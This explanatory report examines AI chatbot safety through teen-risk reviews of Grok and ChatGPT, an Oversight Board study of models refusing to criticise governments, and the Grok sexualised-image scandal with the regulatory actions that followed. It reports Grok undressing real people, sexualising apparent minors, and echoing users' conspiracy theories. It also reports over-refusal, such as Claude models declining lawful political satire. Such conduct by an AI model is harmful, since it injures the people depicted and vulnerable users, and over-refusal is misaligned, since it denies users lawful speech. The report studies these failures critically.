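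Steel and colleagues also gave a commercial reason for measuring harmful answers rather than over-refusal. They argued that competition tends to correct excessive caution, because a product that refuses too much loses users to one that doesn't. Harming someone rarely loses the company a customer, so they saw no comparable pressure towards safety. If they are right, competition would loosen safeguards even without a notably permissive rival. But they did not test the argument, and Meta AI regularly blocks harmless messages, which suggests that any correction of excessive caution is slow.

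### Why Grok and ChatGPT got the same rating

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated both Grok and ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s in 2026, the worst of its five ratings. The overall rating is not an average, so a product can do well in several areas and still be rated unacceptable.

Between November 2025 and January 2026, testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Grok posed as users aged 13 to 17. They used the app, the website and the Grok account on X, on free and paid plans, with Kids Mode on and off. The website did not ask users their age, and the app accepted whatever age they gave.

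Klein (2026), in *‘Grok’ Chatbot Is Bad for Kids, Review Finds*, reported that a review placed Grok among the "worst" chatbots available. With Kids Mode on, Grok still generated sexualised images and discussed fetishes in detail, and long conversations with the companion character meant for teenagers turned into erotic roleplay. When testers described paranoid beliefs, Grok agreed with them and added new conspiracy theories. It responded appropriately to only the most explicit statements about self-harm.

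The review supports these findings with examples, so it shows what a teenager could encounter on Grok but not how often. The testers avoided sophisticated attacks that most teenagers could not carry out, so the examples are more worrying than similar ones from an audit that used such attacks.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026, reports tests of ChatGPT from before and after OpenAI launched a teen version in August. The teen version is a set of restrictions and features for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media ran the first tests that summer and repeated them after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all.

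Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource. ChatGPT offered at least one in 77% of those cases before the launch and 74% afterwards. The required standard was 95%. The share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and for depression prompts it fell from 63% to 3%. ChatGPT did encourage teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often, with the rate rising from 87% to 94%.

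Testers also linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent account received an alert. OpenAI told the reviewers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the accounts had been linked for longer. In a separate test, accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13.

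ChatGPT refused every test request for romantic or sexual roleplay, though it slipped into the role of a partner in some other exchanges. It also generally did not supply self-harm methods or extreme diet plans. Its main failure was not reliably getting help to a teenager in crisis, whereas Grok itself produced much of the harmful material. Parents worried about explicit content would have good reason to prefer ChatGPT, but they might never receive an alert if their child were in crisis. Better content filters would do little to fix ChatGPT's missing alerts.

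The launch of the teen version may not have caused the fall in hotline referrals, since OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. The before-and-after figures don't contradict the 38% failure rate that Steel and colleagues found in ChatGPT's app, because their simulated user kept pressing for harmful content, while most of Common Sense Media's testers behaved like teenagers asking for help or company.

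A company's reputation for strictness does not guarantee that its chatbot will respond well to teenagers with mental health problems. Common Sense Media's *Major AI Chatbots Unsafe for Teen Mental Health Support* (2025) reported that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI all consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions that affect young people. Training a model to refuse more requests will not fix this, because the failure is in missing symptoms rather than agreeing to harmful requests.

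Chatbots can also be too cautious. ChatGPT for Teens offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists judged that none of the 30 needed them. Common Sense Media warned that teenagers who keep seeing unnecessary referrals may have stopped reading them by the time they need one.

### Refusing to criticise governments

Over-refusal can also restrict political speech. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether ten models refuse more often to criticise some governments than others. The board is a group of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta funds the board, as The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* pointed out, and one of the models tested was Meta's.

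The board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In March 2026 its testers asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets in each place: a named leader, a public office, an institution and the government as a whole. They made every request five times. Five further prompts asked for political opinions or material about violence, bringing the total to 13,524 responses. Automated classifiers identified the refusals and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

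On average, the models refused 14% of the flyers and limericks about the five freer places and 34% of those about the other five. Refusal rates varied widely between models, as the results for eight of them show.

| Model | Refusals, five freer places | Refusals, five places that punish criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
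| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |

Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.1, refused 47.5% of the requests about Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and 82.5% of those about Taiwan. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places despite its strong protections for speech, largely because of the Claude models. Only China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia had higher rates, according to a summary that CounterVortex republished from The New Humanitarian. Turkey, which punishes criticism, therefore ranked below Taiwan.

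Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated named leaders inconsistently. It wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the crown prince of Saudi Arabia. In some refusals, it wrote that it did not produce such material about any political leader. The Oversight Board cautions that a model's explanation of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

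The board sent its requests from an Australian internet address, so compliance with the law where the user was does not explain the refusals. For example, a Thai student in Sydney who wants a flyer for a protest outside the Thai consulate is breaking no Australian law, but a model may refuse her because Thailand imprisons critics of its king.

A refusal might still be meant to protect someone, since several models' responses cited the danger to people associated with a flyer. A protester in Riyadh does face risks that one in London does not, but can already judge those risks better than the model can. The same refusal also stops people who face no danger.

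The board could not establish why the models behaved this way. The cause might be training data, safety training that has generalised badly, deliberate restrictions or a mixture. GPT-5.2's nearly equal rates look more like a general reluctance to write political material, which would fit OpenAI's ban on campaigning. Anthropic's current rules allow open campaigning, so its models' refusals go beyond what those rules require, but the two Claude models date from August and September 2025 and may reflect the company's older, stricter rules.

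The study used a small number of prompts, all in English. It also tested models through cloud services with the optional content filters switched off, so the companies' own apps may refuse more or less often.

The country did not significantly affect refusals of the other kinds of request. Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time in both groups, and refused requests for material about violence 94% of the time for the freer places and 92% for the others.

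### Openness to lawful but controversial requests

In 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested a wider range of lawful speech by giving each of eight models 64 controversial prompts on subjects such as elections, human rights and misinformation. The models from xAI, Meta and Mistral answered most openly, while Alibaba's was uniquely restrictive on sensitive issues. Every model except DeepSeek's was more willing to set out an argument in the abstract than to write it as a social media post. The Oversight Board similarly found that most models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks.

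Refusals were less common than in a similar exercise in 2024, and The Future of Free Speech now describes outright refusal as rare. Some models instead argued against the position the user had asked them to support. A count of refusals leaves out these answers, even though the user still doesn't get what they asked for.

The fall in refusals is a loosening, so it meets the second condition of the test for a race to the bottom, but it does not show that xAI or any other permissive company caused it. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues cite evidence that companies had worked directly on reducing refusals. Meta reported that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4, and OpenAI introduced a training method that aims for a safe answer instead of a flat refusal. The study did not test whether harmful answers increased as refusals fell.

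Grok 4 came first in their overall ranking, but that ranking measured openness to lawful speech, so it does not conflict with Grok's rating from Common Sense Media. xAI was the only one of the eight companies without rules on hate speech. An adult researching a contentious subject may benefit from the same permissiveness that makes Grok unsuitable for a 13-year-old.

### Why a single ranking misleads

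Meta is hard to place on any scale from strict to permissive. Its app resisted 95% of the attempts in the McGill audit. Its Llama 4 model was among the most open to controversial but lawful requests, but Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the requests to criticise governments that punish criticism. In another review, Common Sense Media judged Meta AI an unacceptable risk for teenagers because it regularly missed clear signs of self-harm. These tests covered different versions and products, but the four results would be compatible even if Meta had changed nothing between them.

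A single model can be just as uneven. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and limerick that the Oversight Board requested, yet it was among the models least likely to say whether a user should support a government. It gave harmful answers in 58% of the McGill conversations before Google replaced it.

Combining such results into one score can hide the differences. Suppose a reviewer averages the rate of harmful answers in the McGill audit with the rate of refusals to criticise the five governments that punish criticism. Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers in 58% of conversations and refused none of the political requests, so it averages 29%. Claude averages about 31%, if the reviewer combines Haiku's 2% on harmful answers with Sonnet's 59% on political refusals. The scores are almost equal, although the failures are of opposite kinds. The average also gives refusing to write a limerick the same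 weight as helping with a terrorist attack.

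## Grok and the sexualised images of 2025 and 2026

xAI sold Grok from the start as the chatbot that would answer what others refused. Musk marketed it in 2023 as an "anti-woke" assistant that would take "spicy" questions too taboo for other AI systems, as Lawfare recounts. At first this permissiveness was mostly a matter of politics and tone. By the summer of 2025 it extended to sex, and by the end of the year people were using Grok to undress strangers in public.

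### From "anti-woke" to "spicy"

On 8 July 2025 the Grok account on X praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, apologised and blamed a code change that had made the bot echo extremist posts by X's users. The company's acceptable use policy had no rule on hate speech, and it governed what customers did with Grok, not what xAI's own account posted.

xAI released Grok 4 the next day. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the missing system card with Musk's long-standing warnings about the dangers of AI. The card that eventually appeared, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. In it xAI reported that Grok 4 refused almost all harmful requests with the added safeguards, and that it turned down only those with "a clear intent to commit harm". That standard works well enough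 for someone who asks for nerve gas. It works less well for "put her in a bikini", which some of the people who later typed it may have regarded as a joke.

Within days of the launch, paying subscribers also got animated companions. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* described the first two as a possessive anime girlfriend called Ani and a crass red panda called Bad Rudy. The Washington Post obtained Ani's instructions for a February 2026 investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. xAI had told the character to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be extremely jealous, and to be "always a little horny". None of this broke the company's rules, because Ani is fictional and xAI's January 2025 policy did not ban erotica.

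"Spicy" mode followed in August and let users of Grok's website generate adult images, including full nudity. Musk later put the limit for American users at "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", roughly what an R-rated film may show. xAI's policy already prohibited pornographic likenesses of real people, but The Verge reported that spicy mode had produced nude videos of Taylor Swift in its first weeks.

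xAI's policy at the time also had a gap, because it did not mention undressing. A picture of a colleague in a bikini is humiliating if she never agreed to it, but it is not obviously pornographic, so a user could have argued that only the vaguer clause on privacy and publicity rights applied. Much of what people wanted was pictures of this kind, showing bikinis or underwear. The policy did ban sexualised pictures of children outright.

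### The image episode by date

Users were asking Grok to undress people months before December 2025. One person who worked on Grok's image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that they had often seen such requests since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June a post on X about the problem drew more than 27 million views.

In December xAI merged its editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could reply to a stranger's photograph with a short editing request, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly underneath. An Independent article republished by Newswav dates the feature to 29 December.

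An early case became known through an apology on Grok's account for an image of two girls, estimated to be 12 to 16 years old, in sexualised clothing. According to the apology, the image dated from 28 December and xAI was reviewing the matter. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) lists the apology in its timeline as Grok's. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that a user had prompted the chatbot to write it, and xAI itself had been silent for days. The apology was therefore not an admission by the company, and it is very weak evidence that xAI was reviewing the matter.

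On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. The Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson's New York Times article, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). They date the surge in interest to Musk's posts. That is plausible, but the editing feature was only two days old, so the counts can't separate his influence from the novelty of the tool.

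The same date appears on a new version of xAI's safety framework. xAI (2025) said there that Grok's public presence on X helped safety, because the company could watch how people used the model and respond rapidly to risks. The framework is mainly about weapons of mass destruction and large-scale violence, so xAI was not promising to look for bikini pictures, but it had told readers that it was watching the account.

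On 2 January Bloomberg Law reported on the images of minors, which X later took down. xAI did not answer Bloomberg Law's request for comment. The next day Musk warned users that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. A spokesperson for X repeated the warning and said that the company removes illegal content and permanently suspends accounts, according to TechSpot. In these statements, neither Musk nor the spokesperson addressed why Grok was making the images.

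X then restricted image generation by the Grok account to paying users. Conger and colleagues date the change to 8 January and AI Forensics dates it to 9 January, though time zones could explain the difference. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and made virtually all of them afterwards. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still use Grok to digitally undress people. AI Forensics concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

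On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. The share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing had already fallen, from about half around New Year to less than 10% on 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics. Several governments had opened investigations by then, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok.

### What still worked afterwards

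The restrictions were strongest where the public could see the results. On X, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis after mid-January, though it still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Horvath, writing for NBC News, found that users could still remove clothing from pictures of non-consenting people in Grok's own app, on its website and in the separate Grok tab inside X. Peters, in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*, reported for The Verge that it was still easy to get sexualised edits of real people after the announcement.

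xAI had promised to block such images in the Grok app only where they were illegal, and Washington Post reporters could still make them in the United States.

The website also produced more explicit material than the reply account had. AI Forensics examined two thousand conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It also found deepfakes of politicians and some people it suspected were minors. The collection shows what the website could produce, but not how often it did. The group passed the material to French regulators.

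According to South West Londoner, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January. In June, five months after the announcement, WIRED found sexualised fakes of famous women among the public creations on Grok's image service. xAI removed the links WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

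### How many images there were

Four groups or people measured the flood on X, and each counted something slightly different.

For *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January, regardless of their content. A Google model classified each image by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got the same proportions.

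Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, watched the account for 24 hours in the first full week of January. She counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

Conger and colleagues used the largest set, 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One AI model identified the images of women, another classified those images as sexual or not, and the reporters then reviewed a selection. They applied the share of sexualised images of women in this set to the 4.4 million images posted over nine days, and estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

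The CCDH estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images in 11 days, based on a random sample of 20,000 from the about 4.6 million images it made in that time. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

| Who measured | Period | Images examined | What they counted | Share of images |
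|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec to 1 Jan | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | One day's posts | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 Jan | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 Dec to 8 Jan | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

The differences mostly come from definitions and dates. The Times's figure is lowest because its reporters left out men and children and chose a conservative threshold. Oh's figures are the hardest to fit with the others because her share is the highest, but her hourly count of 6,700 is well below the CCDH's average of about 11,400. She may have captured only part of the account's output or picked a quieter day.

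None of the four totals is a count of non-consensual images. The CCDH could not tell whether the people shown had agreed, or whether the original photographs were already sexualised. If a model asked Grok to put her in a different bikini, the resulting image would count towards the three million. Bouchaud's data on who was asking suggests that such cases were a minority. About 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person asking Grok had not written the original post. But these figures cover every kind of request, and only about a quarter of the mentions, or possibly more, asked for an image. AI Forensics' later policy brief describes all 50,000 posts as image requests, but the original report does not support this.

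The CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children needs the most care because it is extrapolated from 101 images. The centre found those 101 among the 20,000 images it sampled, according to the table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 0.5% of the sample, and 0.5% of 4.6 million images is about 23,000 (the exact result was 23,338). Even if the centre classified every image correctly, sampling error means the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

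The method was sound for a quick estimate. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), an AI classifier sorted the images, and staff then checked by hand every one it had flagged as showing a child. A spokesperson for the centre also called the figure an estimate. The errors came when others repeated it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, wrote that Grok had generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This wording treats the middle of a range as a minimum and replaces "sexualised", which for the CCDH includes swimwear, with a legal category that is usually narrower.

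AI Forensics' figure is also easy to misread. Its model estimated that 2% of the images showed someone aged 18 or younger, but most of those people were not in revealing clothes. Bouchaud checked that subset by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. The same rate across 4.6 million images would give about 7,000, less than a third of the CCDH's estimate. But his sample was not random and mostly came from before the peak, and he considered only clothing, while the CCDH also considered poses. "Thousands" is therefore a safe description, and 23,000 is the best single estimate for the peak.

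Some of the worst material may never have appeared on X. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reported that the foundation's researchers had seen topless pictures of girls on a dark-web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok. The attribution rests on those users' word. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok".

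### Why it happened

Musk said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes gets an unexpected result, which the company then fixes. This does not fit the evidence from X, where the users AI Forensics studied told Grok what they wanted without using any tricks.

xAI did have a relevant safeguard on paper. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, the company described input filters that reject requests for child sexual abuse material. It has not explained why they failed, or whether they covered image edits on X at all. Bouchaud's examples suggest one possible reason. Under a picture that a teenager had posted of herself, a man wrote "put her in a tiny black bikini". Nothing in those words indicates a child, so a filter that read only the text would let them through. But another request under the same post described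 a sexual act in detail, and Grok complied with that too. A basic text filter should have caught it.

Siddiqui and colleagues give the most detailed account of the company's role. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. Many sources spoke anonymously, so the claims are allegations, though several have more than one source. xAI, X and Musk did not respond to the newspaper's detailed questions.

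By this account, Musk spent much of his time at xAI after he left his government post in May 2025, and pressed staff to make Grok more popular. He promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to the chatbot. Around the same time, the company asked staff who train Grok to sign a waiver about exposure to sexual and violent content. Reviewers had previously skipped sexual material so that the model would not learn to make it. By summer, according to two people, that rule had changed, and one was told it was fine to label AI-generated nudes. In September 2025, Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* summarised earlier interviews with xAI workers, which included similar accounts of staff reviewing explicit images and audio.

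xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at rivals such as OpenAI, and this is the detail that other writers quote most. A later report by The Information, as summarised by Herald Business, put the team at about six late in the year and said it had since shrunk. Both numbers are small, and they are compatible if xAI hired a few people in the autumn. But the Post describes the team's job as preventing major harms such as cyberweapons, so a larger team might not have been checking for bikini pictures either.

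The Post also reported failures more directly related to the images. X's own safety staff repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. X caught child abuse images mainly by matching them against a database of known ones, a method that can't recognise an image Grok has just generated. Three senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving.

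If this is accurate, xAI's managers knew about the risk and launched the feature anyway. A former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company, and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. Departing staff may have grievances, and Musk attributed some departures to a restructuring to work faster. But his public remarks fit the claim about censorship. When the British regulator opened an investigation, he said that the United Kingdom wanted "any excuse for censorship", as Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reported.

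In March 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office said that the controversy "may have been deliberately generated" to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June. The office had passed this suspicion to the US Justice Department and to lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to CP24's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026). Le Monde reported that prosecutors read several of Musk's posts from the height of the controversy as incitements to make non-consensual images.

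Fortune (2026) noted that X's French lawyer was not immediately available to comment on the suspicion, and that X did not respond when the Associated Press asked in April about Musk's summons to Paris. Musk had earlier called the summons and a search of X's Paris offices a "political attack". French prosecutors have since opened a criminal investigation.

There is little public evidence for the suspicion. Musk posted approvingly about the images and boasted about Grok's popularity as criticism grew, but someone who found the pictures funny and enjoyed the traffic would have done the same without considering the share price. Showing a plan to inflate the value of the companies would take internal messages or testimony, and prosecutors have published neither. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which by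 then owned xAI, warned investors in its prospectus that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations. Companies must disclose such risks, so the warning is little evidence of what anyone was hoping for in January.

### xAI's posture in late 2026

Besides the newer ban on nudifying real people, SpaceXSI's current policy forbids users from bypassing safeguards with adversarial prompts, stripping watermarks from images, or running websites that sell prohibited output. These rules all apply to users, and the policy does not describe what the company itself will do to prevent prohibited images.

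The company has not given up permissiveness as a selling point. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reported that SpaceX's listing documents still described "Spicy" image and "Unhinged" voice modes as features of Grok. The model cards published since the scandal have a similar emphasis. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, xAI aims to refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law "without over-refusing", and in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from July, it prefers "non-intrusive safeguards" that don't restrict legitimate uses. Other developers also want to avoid over-refusal, but few had just been through a scandal because their models refused too little.

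The newest model card, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dates from August and mainly covers capabilities, starting with coding, though it includes some safety tests, among them one on self-harm. Grok 4.7 followed in September with what the company called "an entirely new safeguard stack". SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes the model as the strongest the company had tested at refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. The announcement gives figures for hacking and biology but none for images, partly because Grok 4.7 is a model for coding and office work, and the company offers its image generator, Imagine, as a separate product. The figures therefore don't show whether Imagine would now undress a real person in a photograph.

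### What xAI gained

The first condition for a race to the bottom is that the permissive company gains, and xAI clearly gained attention and users, at least for a while. Grok rose into the top ten free iPhone apps in January, after being dozens of places below ChatGPT. Its average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period of December. X's head of product said on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, although he did not mention the images.

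It is less clear that permissiveness caused the gain. Grok was in the news around the world, and xAI had just given everyone on X a new editing tool, so some people probably downloaded the app out of curiosity. A report from June is better evidence of lasting demand. *Over half of traffic to Musk's AI Grok is adult content* (Lee, 2026) says two former employees told The Information that more than half of Grok's traffic involved pornography, adult role-play or similar material. If they are right, adult content accounts for a large part of Grok's use even without a scandal. But Grok could offer most of that content without letting users digitally undress people they know, so xAI did not necessarily need the weak safeguards that caused the scandal.

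SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in litigation, partly because of complaints about Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The profits are harder to find than these costs. The most useful number would be how many people subscribed in January to keep making the pictures, but the company has not published it.

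## How governments responded to the Grok images

Governments responded to the Grok images by blocking the service, using existing laws, and passing new ones. The blocks came within days and ended within weeks. The British and EU cases against X were still undecided eleven months later, and the EU's new ban did not take effect until 2 December 2026.

### Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X two notices, and found from the replies that the company relied mainly on users to report harmful images. A woman can report an altered photograph of herself only after someone has posted it, when her colleagues may already have seen it.

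Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, once its regulator was satisfied that X had added safeguards. Indonesia did so on 1 February, after X sent the country's communications ministry a letter listing steps against misuse. The ministry said it would block Grok again if it found new violations.

The blocks lasted 12 and 22 days. They covered Grok but not X, and anyone could get round them with a VPN, which hides a user's location. Still, they produced written commitments faster than any other official action. It is less clear whether they caused X's announcement on 14 January that the Grok account would stop editing real people into revealing clothing. The announcement came four days after the first block but also two days after Britain opened its case, and the change applied worldwide, which neither blocking government had the power to demand.

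Britain and the EU can also block a service, but the process is slower. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, said in February that it must ask a court, that the law sets a high bar, and that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of their effect on free expression. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) describes the EU's threshold as also very high, essentially requiring that a platform has refused to remove illegal content and that a court is involved. This caution leaves victims waiting for months, but a ministry that can block a chatbot overnight over deepfakes can use the same power against satire.

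### Britain's case against X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later. The Act requires X to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once it knows about it. X is not liable under the Act for every illegal picture a user posts, so Ofcom has to show that X's systems were inadequate, which takes longer than showing that the pictures were harmful.

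Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) puts the maximum fine at a tenth of the company's qualifying revenue worldwide, or £18 million if that is more. If very serious failures continue, a court can also order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from the platform.

The standalone Grok service mostly falls outside the Act, which covers services where users encounter one another's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. If a man asks the Grok account on X to undress his colleague in a photo she posted, the picture appears under her post, where other users can see it, so X's duties apply. If he makes the same picture in the Grok app and keeps it on his phone, no other user encounters it, and Grok has not searched the web to make it. Ofcom could then examine only whether a service that produces pornography had checked that he was an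 adult. In February it was still considering whether to open a case against xAI over such checks, and said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service.

This gap mattered in practice, because Grok's app and website went on undressing people after X had restricted the public account.

In October 2026 Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content and set aside the part about protecting children from pornography. The Grok images stayed in the case because intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material are illegal content. Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography behind X's age gates, and X fixed the fault when Ofcom raised it. This fix is the most concrete result of the investigation so far, but Ofcom says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation.

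Ofcom made no finding on the duties it set aside and may return to them. For the other duties, it had not yet issued a provisional notice of contravention, which would set out its case and let X reply before a final decision.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, can investigate some uses of Grok that Ofcom cannot, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whether the altered version is posted on a social network or kept on a phone. On 3 February it opened an investigation into how X and xAI developed and deployed Grok. It is examining whether they processed personal data lawfully and built in appropriate safeguards against harmful altered images.

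### The EU's case, and a fine for something else

The European Commission opened its own case over Grok on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. These companies must identify and reduce "systemic risks" in their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm related to gender-based violence. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

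X's own annual risk reports may be the best evidence against it. Vergnolle found that none of the three X had produced mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and judged its controls adequate. If Grok belonged in those reports, the Commission could find that X breached its duty to assess risks without having to establish how many pictures there were or who appeared in them.

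X could answer that Grok is a separate service provided by a separate company. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok was either part of X or a "related system", which the Act also covers. This is one scholar's reading, and the Commission had not ruled on the question by 3 December.

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, several weeks before the surge, over transparency rather than the images. The fine concerned the blue checkmark that X sold to users, its archive of advertisements, and researchers' access to its data.

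### The French criminal inquiry

In France the risk extends to Musk personally. The inquiry began in early 2025, about a year before the images appeared, after members of parliament complained about X (Morales, 2026, *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*). Two legislators reported the deepfakes on 2 January 2026, and the Paris prosecutor's office added them to the existing file. itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* gives the maximum penalty for the deepfake offence as two years in prison and a €60,000 fine.

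Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. By then the inquiry also covered Holocaust denial by Grok and claims that X had boosted far-right content (Indonesia Tribune, *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk*, 2026), so it is hard to say how much of the French pressure on X comes from the sexual images.

Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced that investigating judges would take over, and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that the judges could do this by summoning them, or by issuing a warrant with the same effect for any who did not appear. Formal investigation can lead to a trial but does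 not establish guilt.

The judges do not seem to have taken that step by late August. *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reports that Johanna Brousse, who leads the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for it then in a forthcoming book. Musk has called the inquiry political, and he could quote a prosecutor's book about an open case to support that claim.

### American states

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January. Two days later, in a cease-and-desist letter, he demanded that the company stop creating and distributing the images and show within five days what it was doing about them. Such a letter is a threat of legal action and does not establish that the company broke the law.

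Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and X Corp. in November 2026, in separate but similar cases. The details come from Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice* (2026), a machine-written French summary of a WIRED report, so they need some caution. According to the summary, the states allege that Grok's makers ignored the industry's safety standards and deliberately kept safeguards weak to attract users to a lagging product. Virginia says the makers saw a market opportunity in sexualised images of real people, including children.

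The complaints reportedly cite internal safety instructions that told Grok to presume good faith and said that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. They also say that xAI sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children tens of thousands of incomplete reports, and that the centre could not act in 90% of cases. If this is right, reporting abuse to the authorities, which sounded like one of xAI's better safeguards, did little.

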